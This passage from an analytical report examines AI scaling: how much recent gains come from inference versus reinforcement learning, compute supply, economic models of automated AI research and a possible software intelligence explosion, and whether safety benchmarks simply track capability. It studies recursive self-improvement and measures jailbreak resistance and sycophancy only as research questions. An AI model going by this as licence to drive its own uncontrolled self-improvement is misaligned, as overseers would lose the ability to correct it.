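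For Anthropic's models, they could also estimate how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer answers. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Claude 3.7 can answer with or without extended thinking, so they treated its gain without thinking as the effect of training and the further gain with thinking as the effect of longer answers. The two effects were about equal. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the gain they attributed to training included some effect of extra inference.

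Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, removed that overlap by comparing the models at equal answer length. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he plotted Claude 3.7's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and found that they rose in a roughly straight line. He then measured how far the older model fell below that line. This gap is the gain from training at the same answer length, and the rise along the line is the gain from longer answers.

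| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics olympiad practice) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older model's, so each use of the model is up to 30 times as expensive. Reasoning training added only about 1% to the cost of making the model.

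The percentages understate the contribution of reinforcement learning, because the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Most of the gain in the third column therefore needed the training as well as the extra tokens. Ord acknowledges this, and his main point still holds. A developer that wants the gain has to pay for the inference every time someone uses the model.

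In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord then asked what further reinforcement learning would bring. OpenAI had announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. Both plotted compute on a logarithmic axis that covered about a 100-fold range and had its numbers removed. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute.

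The second line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many ten-fold increases. If inference compute grows by a factor *I*, the equivalent growth in reinforcement-learning compute is

$$R = I^2$$

By this rule, a 100-fold increase in inference has the same effect as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, and a three-fold increase in inference has about the same effect as a ten-fold increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this fairly well, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 about three times as many to match GPT-5. This fits the rule if each model had ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before, which Ord assumes for GPT-5.

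The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because they started from a small base. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once the two use the same amount, as xAI suggested they did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected one more jump beyond GPT-5, after which gains would no longer come from small increases in total compute.

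He also estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the improvement between two generations of GPT, which came from about 100 times more pretraining. Other work equates that improvement with 1,000 times more inference, which by his rule would require a million times more reinforcement learning. To scale up that much from Grok 4, xAI would need five new data centres for every chip it had used and five years of the world's electricity production.

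The million-fold requirement is very sensitive to the slopes. Taken literally, the o1 readings make one line 1.8 times as steep as the other instead of twice, which lowers the requirement to about 280,000-fold. That is still far out of reach, but the estimate depends heavily on a few points read off an unlabelled chart.

Ord's theoretical explanation also doesn't account for the shallower slope. He notes that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does, but a fixed disadvantage only shifts the line sideways and can't make it less steep. A shallower slope requires something that gets worse as training goes on, possibly the length of the practice answers. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times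 the steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the steps, this alone would halve the slope. A developer could then improve the returns by keeping practice answers short.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reasoning training pays off largely through longer answers, but disputes how long the added cost lasts, because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, later models reason more concisely, and chips get cheaper. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, so the cost fell about three-fold in those eight months, or roughly five-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall five- to ten-fold a year. At the faster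 rate, a capability that costs $50,000 to use at first would cost $500 two years later.

According to the reply itself, this may be too optimistic. Small models trained on larger models' output tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and models below a certain size may be unable to do long practical tasks well.

Epoch AI is also reluctant to draw strong conclusions from the o1 charts. Better training methods can change the slope, and it cites an experiment in which one method's line was more than twice as steep as another's, although at much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement-learning compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the total cost. The controlled experiments described earlier support Epoch AI's caution, because changes to the training recipe altered both the speed of improvement and the ceiling.

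Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different costs. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a fixed level of performance falls very quickly, but also that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Suppose each year's hardest tasks need ten times as much inference as the last year's, and efficiency improves fivefold. Epoch AI is then right about a customer who can wait, because the old tasks become five times cheaper, but Ord is right about a developer that wants to stay at the frontier, where the cost doubles.

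### The trend up to September 2026

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results from earlier ones. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The three measures were the ECI, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. If reasoning training had produced only a single jump, progress should have slowed once developers had used it up.

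The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers have not concentrated on such tasks, and the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Progress may have sped up mainly where developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily. The fourth measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

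Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. It gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, a score of 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier. A straight-line trend fitted to models released up to June had predicted about the same score for Astra, 165, with a 90% range of 162 to 171.

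A different index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, shows much less progress. In the benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scored 61.2 on this index, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than both, at 65.7. Astra's gains over Sol varied even more across individual tests. It scored 64.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks, up from Sol's 22.4%, but improved by less than half a point on a test of life-science work.

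Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of Astra's gain came from scale. OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no compute figure, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size. OpenAI has described its 2026 models only in qualitative terms. LifeArchitect.AI's *GPT 6* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-5.5 "a new pre-train" that drew on perhaps two years of research. So OpenAI returned to pretraining, but it's unclear from the quotation whether the run was larger than GPT-4.5's.

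The table divides Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 using the two Llama rates from the GPT-4.5 comparison, to show how much depends on the missing number.

| If Astra's training compute was | Points from compute at 8 per ten-fold | Left for everything else | Points from compute at 15 per ten-fold | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times GPT-5's | 2 | 15 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 times | 8 | 9 | 15 | 2 |
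| 30 times | 12 | 5 | 22 | −5 |
| 100 times | 16 | 1 | 30 | −13 |

Every row is consistent with the published scores. If the first row is right, OpenAI's methods improved enormously; if the last is right, they stood still or got worse, and the added compute hid this completely. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the Llama rates come from older models without reasoning training and may not apply to Astra. "Everything else" includes longer answers as well as better data and algorithms. A published figure for training compute would rule out most of the table. METR had access to such figures in its review at Anthropic and concluded that compute growth had not caused the recent speed-up there, but no comparable review of Astra exists.

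Some evidence suggests that Astra's gains don't come only from generating more text. OpenAI says that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in about 75. Astra's list price is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, well below GPT-4.5's. Neither the OSWorld result nor the price shows how large the training run was.

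### Whether compute can keep growing

According to Transformer, the pause in 2025 happened because OpenAI could not spare enough chips. You estimated that the company had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year. If GPT-5 had followed the old pattern of 100-fold growth per generation, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, which would have occupied at least 200,000 chips, and probably many more, for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. You said that using about half of them for one run would have been "pretty irresponsible".

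Repeating the 100-fold increase in compute every two years would require ten-fold annual growth, which You considers unrealistic. Repeating it every three years would require nearly five-fold annual growth, which he thinks might be feasible. He did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

Spending has grown quickly since then. Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025, and Alphabet raised its capital spending plan to $85 billion. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that these four companies planned to spend 77% more in 2026 than the $410 billion of 2025. If chips also deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, as Epoch AI estimates, 77% more money buys about 2.6 times as much computing power. That is close to the 2.5-fold growth in the computing power of chips sold, and about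 half the five-fold trend in training compute. The comparison is rough, since capital spending also pays for buildings and work unrelated to AI.

Larger training runs also need more power. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres put xAI's Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. Having that much power at one site helps because training across several sites is less efficient. Developers can still train across sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, but each increase in scale needs new engineering. Tootoonchian said the next tenfold increase would require fault tolerance, the ability to keep training when equipment fails.

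The most optimistic assessment is Epoch AI's study *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. It extrapolated the growth of compute, power and data and examined what might interrupt each. According to the *Epoch impact report 2025*, the study found that every bottleneck could probably be overcome through 2030. Companies could therefore probably keep scaling, but whether investors will keep paying for it depends on what the models earn.

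For a few years, a developer can increase its largest training run faster than its total supply of chips. In 2024, less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models, so the company had room to shift compute from experiments to training. A developer that made this shift would keep improving its models while running fewer of the experiments that produce better methods, and an outsider who saw only benchmark scores would have trouble noticing.

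### Positions on scaling

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to learn from. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. The progress from o3 and GPT-5 during a year of little growth in training compute supports his view. OpenAI's return to pretraining in 2026 suggests that at least one leading developer still finds it worthwhile, perhaps with text that models have written or improved. His more important claim, that another 100-fold increase in scale would not transform what the systems can do, remains untested because no developer has disclosed such a run.

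Sara Hooker, who formerly led Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between compute and performance is weakening, and that small recent models often beat much larger old ones. ECI scores support the second point. Llama 3 8B scored 116 in April 2024, while Falcon-180B, with more than 20 times as many parameters, had scored 112 seven months earlier. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b came within a point of GPT-4.5 in August 2025, although it had the advantage of reasoning. The advantage a model gets from extra compute therefore fades quickly, but more compute still helps at any given time. Models released together usually rank by size. GPT-5 scored 150, its mini version 146 and its nano version 141.

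Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to language models themselves. He argues that predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world works, and that small errors accumulate as a model writes until long answers go wrong. The evidence so far is against the claim about errors. METR's time horizon has grown faster since reasoning models arrived, and these models can notice and correct some of their mistakes. The claim about the physical world is harder to test, because the main indexes consist mostly of text, mathematics and code. ARC-AGI-3 requires models to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on it with settings that OpenAI changed, while ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% with its standard setup. Even the lower score suggests that language models can handle some new problems, but the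 environments are simple simulations, so success in them is only weak evidence of physical skill.

Dario Amodei expects scaling to keep working. In the 2025 essay that described compute multipliers, he wrote that larger training runs smoothly improve performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and that reinforcement learning was still at an early, cheap point on its own scaling curve. The steady rise of the ECI since then fits his forecast, but it also fits the view that better methods caused most of the improvement. He later called for slower development for safety reasons, but did not withdraw the forecast.

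Several people who work closely with the data think pretraining has only paused. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that it was on hold until returns to reasoning fell to the same level as returns to pretraining. Rohan Pandey, another former OpenAI researcher, said people were judging pretraining before the new data centres were ready. Epoch AI made the most specific forecast, that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 now exists, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the forecast without a compute figure.

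Ord's forecast can be checked only in part. He expected the boost from compute to weaken after one more cheap round of reinforcement learning. Over the next 11 months, the frontier rose by about 17 points, with no sign of a slowdown. This is evidence against an early stall in capabilities, but weaker evidence against his account of compute, because new pretraining, more inference or AI systems that help with research could each have kept progress steady.

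## Economic models of compute and research

Economists try to estimate how much progress developers would have made with fewer chips or more researchers, because the record of released models can't show this. They use a production function, a formula for how much output a company gets from a given mix of inputs. Here the inputs are research effort and experiment compute, and the output is progress on algorithms. If the two inputs can replace each other, a developer with weak researchers can make up for them by running more experiments. But if research needs both, extra chips add little without people who know what to test.

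### When one input stays fixed

Most of the models discussed here use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*K* is experiment compute, *L* is research effort and *γ* is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company uses about *σ*% more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

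Suppose research effort and compute have equal weight and both start at 1, so output is also 1, and that research effort then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. With easy substitution (*σ* = 2), output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^0.5)^2, or 4.3. With almost no substitution (*σ* = 0.1), it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^−9)^(−1/9), or 1.08. In the second case, ten times the research effort brings only 8% more progress, because the researchers don't have the chips to test their additional ideas.

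| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the research effort | With 100 times | With unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6× | 32× |
| 0.1 | 1.08× | 1.08× | 1.08× |

With equal weights, swapping the two inputs doesn't change the formula's result, so the table also applies to a developer that buys ten times the experiment compute without hiring anyone.

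The third row uses an elasticity from Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems automate AI research and software progress keeps speeding up without more chips. Davidson calculates that, at this elasticity, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. So even if compute eventually limits the speed-up, it can still be very large.

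A commenter objected that the ratio of researchers to compute has varied by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive and concluded that the elasticity is probably higher. He thought the objection was weaker if researchers need experiments close to the size of a frontier training run, because those experiments grow with the models.

### Estimates from four companies

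The data give opposite answers depending on which of these inputs one counts. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

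*H* is the number of employees, *w* their average wage and *r* the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, *σ* is 2.

Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company probably had at the time.

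This version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute and researchers easily substitute for each other. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute, instead of raw compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean almost no substitution.

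The results differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of an operation falls to a tenth and frontier training runs grow 100-fold, an experiment at frontier scale costs ten times as much as before. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is measured in operations, they shifted spending towards an input that had become cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. But the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages, so measuring compute in experiments suggests that the companies couldn't do without it.

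Both estimates have a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues report a later estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The elasticity would not change if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, but both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time. The second is especially fragile because, with a fixed ratio, the number of experiments that the compute allows never changes in the data. That estimate therefore comes entirely from changes in headcount, after accounting for training compute.

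There is still some reason to take the second version seriously. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the elasticity, but the elasticity changed completely. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence inconclusive.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the best way forward is to run experiments. A company could give research teams random amounts of staff and compute, then measure how much each team achieves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the staff with AI agents to cut the cost. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

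### The compute behind past inventions

Most past inventions did not take much compute, which suggests that useful research does not need near-frontier experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute in the experiments that introduced each one. The Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the efficiency gain up to 2023, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. That is less than a ten-millionth of Grok 4's training compute.

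A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Many were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a model to check that the results were as good. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. For example, researchers need hundreds of chips to test a method for dividing work between that many.

Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if projects had been limited to the compute of GPT-2's training run or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Frontier training compute grew about twice as fast, so the typical innovation needed a shrinking fraction of the compute used in a frontier run.

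These figures cover only pretraining methods in open models, and they leave out failed experiments and most later checks that a method still helps in much larger models. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so some inventions may have needed less than Barnett counted. The evidence fits a pattern in which researchers find ideas on small machines but need large ones to learn which ideas are worth using. Compute would then limit how quickly a developer can adopt improvements, even if the developer has plenty of ideas.

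### If compute growth slows

The worked example at the start assumed that software progress would continue at the same speed after compute stopped growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption, that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is experiment compute. A larger *λ* means that extra experiments bring more progress, and a larger *β* means that improvements become harder to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *E^λ*/*A^β*. That rate can stay steady only if *E^λ* and *A^β* grow equally fast. In the long run, therefore,

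$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

where each *g* is an exponential growth rate. If the growth rate of experiment compute halves, the growth rate of software efficiency eventually halves too.

For the hypothetical developer with five-fold compute growth and three-fold software progress, this makes a slowdown much worse.

| Growth in compute, per year | Effective compute if software progress stays at 3× | Software progress if it depends on compute | Effective compute in that case |
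|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 15× | 3× | 15× |
| 2.5× | 7.5× | 1.9× | 4.7× |
| No growth | 3× | fades towards 1× | fades towards 1× |

If compute stops growing, the next 15-fold gain takes about 8 years with *λ* at 0.5 and about 32 years with *λ* at 1, compared with 2.5 years in the original example. The wait would be even longer because scale-dependent gains disappear when training runs stop growing. A developer in this position has been getting its software progress from compute, and could not tell from its earlier record how far progress would fall.

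Whitfill and colleagues used their model to forecast METR's time horizon. They argued that because time horizon and compute had both grown at steady exponential rates, the growth of one should be proportional to the growth of the other. They checked this against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in compute but use nearly the same methods. Time horizon rose with compute in both families, along similar, roughly straight lines on logarithmic axes. However, the lines levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families provide only limited evidence.

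The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

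The delays depend on several assumptions. When the researchers let returns to compute diminish, as the levelling-off might suggest, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, since halving compute growth still cut the growth rate of the time horizon by 45%, compared with 50% without them. A larger omission is the model leaves out any contribution by AI systems to research, which rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers.

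### Compute that buys research effort

In 2026, developers began to get a noticeable amount of research effort from compute. For most of the period that Whitfill and Wu studied, people did the research, with some help from chatbots towards the end. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates the change inside the company to 2025, when its models began to write and edit whole files of code on their own.

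Whitfill and Wu's theory covers the extreme case in which an AI system can do everything a human researcher can:

$$L = H + \frac{A\,K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

Total research effort is the human staff plus the number of AI researchers the company can run on its inference compute, *K*_inf. Each AI researcher needs *c* units of effective compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then work on the next improvement.

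Current AI systems can't fully replace researchers, but companies are already spending heavily on using them for research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues report. A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At $600 a day, 250 working days would come to $150,000 per researcher. So compute can now make up for a shortage of research staff by supplying labour directly, as well as by allowing more experiments and larger training runs.

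The speed-up has been uneven. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. Anthropic described this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the principle that the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. If review takes a fifth of the original working time and everything else becomes instantaneous, the whole process is only five times as fast.

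In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published the same month, reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. This calculation is crude, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, but the estimate is too uncertain to confirm or rule out a doubling.

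### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI systems that help with research can speed up progress without setting off a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if human labour and compute stopped growing. Their condition for it is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. It is set to 1 because efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The last factor is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). It is set to 6.5, or 15 points for a tenfold rise.

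The middle factor is how much effective research effort rises when models gain one index point. The other two factors multiply to 6.5, so this one has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests an effect smaller than 15% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity benefit from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a four-fold benefit. That is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), whereas 15% per point would have compounded to about nine-fold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, but they also think the benefit per point has been rising, so an average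 over this period may understate the current feedback.

The threshold is uncertain. If software progress is tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Ho guesses, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% and the feedback would already be strong enough. If ten times the compute adds only eight index points, as in the Llama 3.1 family, the threshold rises to 29%. These two changes partly offset each other, because a lower return to compute also implies that software accounted for more of past progress. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the researchers, calls the calibration a very loose first draft and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

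Even feedback strong enough to pass the threshold may not last, because AI might improve only some of the algorithms used in training. If two processes each account for half of the cost and AI makes one of them almost free, total efficiency only doubles. Progress would speed up for a while and then depend on the process that AI had not improved. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, particularly in work where results are easy to check.

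AI capability can also grow through a feedback loop that needs no research. Better models earn more money or attract more investment, the developer buys more chips, and a larger training run produces a better model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can raise capability while algorithmic efficiency stays the same. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combined this financial loop with the research loop. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in a finite time. Bottlenecks did not change this result if automation advanced fast enough.

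*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into further improvement with how quickly further progress becomes harder. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, the feedback is self-sustaining, and each improvement leads to more improvement in the next development cycle. Rapid progress is poor evidence of this, because a company with very productive researchers can advance quickly while the ratio is below 1. A company can also pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

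### Data or compute as the limit

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. It notes that software progress reduces the need for data as well as compute, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, so more experiments don't require more text.

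Data quality is a harder problem. Developers now improve it largely by drawing on human expertise, such as demonstrations by professionals. Once AI systems exceed human ability, they would have to create better examples themselves. New methods would also lack the millions of human-written explanations that today's models learn from. Forethought expects these obstacles to slow every step of progress by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. But the acceleration could disappear if the slowdown grew from one step to the next, and Forethought's case that it would stay constant rests mostly on reasoning, with little measurement.

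Forethought treats compute as a more serious limit. If holding training compute constant would halve the pace of algorithmic progress, because so many gains depend on scale, the estimated return to research would also halve. Forethought says this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. Its argument about data doesn't answer this objection about compute, and Forethought doesn't claim that it does.

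The main reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) argues that a developer with a fixed stock of chips could run training and experiments faster as efficiency improved. This holds for experiments that aim at a fixed capability, but not if researchers have to test ideas at close to the full size of the developer's largest run, because better algorithms raise the effective compute of the experiment and the largest run equally. A developer whose chips can run ten near-frontier experiments a year can still run only ten after its algorithms become 100 times as efficient.

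Epoch AI finds the compute-bottleneck argument suggestive but thinks that the evidence for it is shaky and that automated researchers might find ways around the bottleneck, such as learning to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu's formula allows for such prediction, but they assume that it never improves. If AI researchers could draw reliable conclusions from experiments a tenth of the present size, the same chips would support ten times as many. The newest models often omit compute bottlenecks. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analyses when AI labour can replace human labour in research but explicitly sets aside limits on training and experiment compute.

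## Whether safety measurements improve with scale

Some safety scores rise with general capability alone. For example, a model that understands English and everyday life better will answer more questions correctly on a test that asks which of two actions is morally wrong. Greater capability gives a model no obvious advantage on tests that measure whether it lies under pressure or can be tricked into helping with a crime. To find out whether capability growth is hiding a lack of safety-specific progress, researchers first need to know which safety scores would have risen anyway.

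### Which safety scores follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first systematic attempt to find out. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning and maths, and combined them into one score per model:

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j}{s_j}$$

Here *x*_ij is model *i*'s result on benchmark *j*. Subtracting the benchmark's average result and dividing by its standard deviation *s*_j puts every benchmark on the same scale. Principal component analysis sets the weights *w*_j so that the score captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This single score captured about 71% of that variation, because models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the others.

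The researchers then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, which is a rough guide to what counts as high. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low. They also had estimates of training compute for 21 of the models. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model.

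| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally wrong | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get round safety training | −0.31 | −0.15 |
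| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could improve these scores by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

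Small details of a test can decide which group it belongs to. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, includes questions that can't be answered from the text provided. More capable models did slightly worse on these (a correlation of −0.37). In a control version, the text does contain the answer. Scores on that version correlated with capability at 0.77, since it mainly tests reading comprehension. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has nonetheless reported scores on the control version as a safety result.

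The formula used to score a test matters too. A well-calibrated model is right 60% of the time when it is 60% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = (\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence})^2 + \text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{accuracy})$$

If a model has the same confidence in every answer, its Brier score is the squared gap between its confidence and its accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Lower is better. A model that is 60% confident and 60% accurate is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that is 99% confident and 90% accurate is overconfident but gets a much better score of 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based only on the first term correlated at 0.20.

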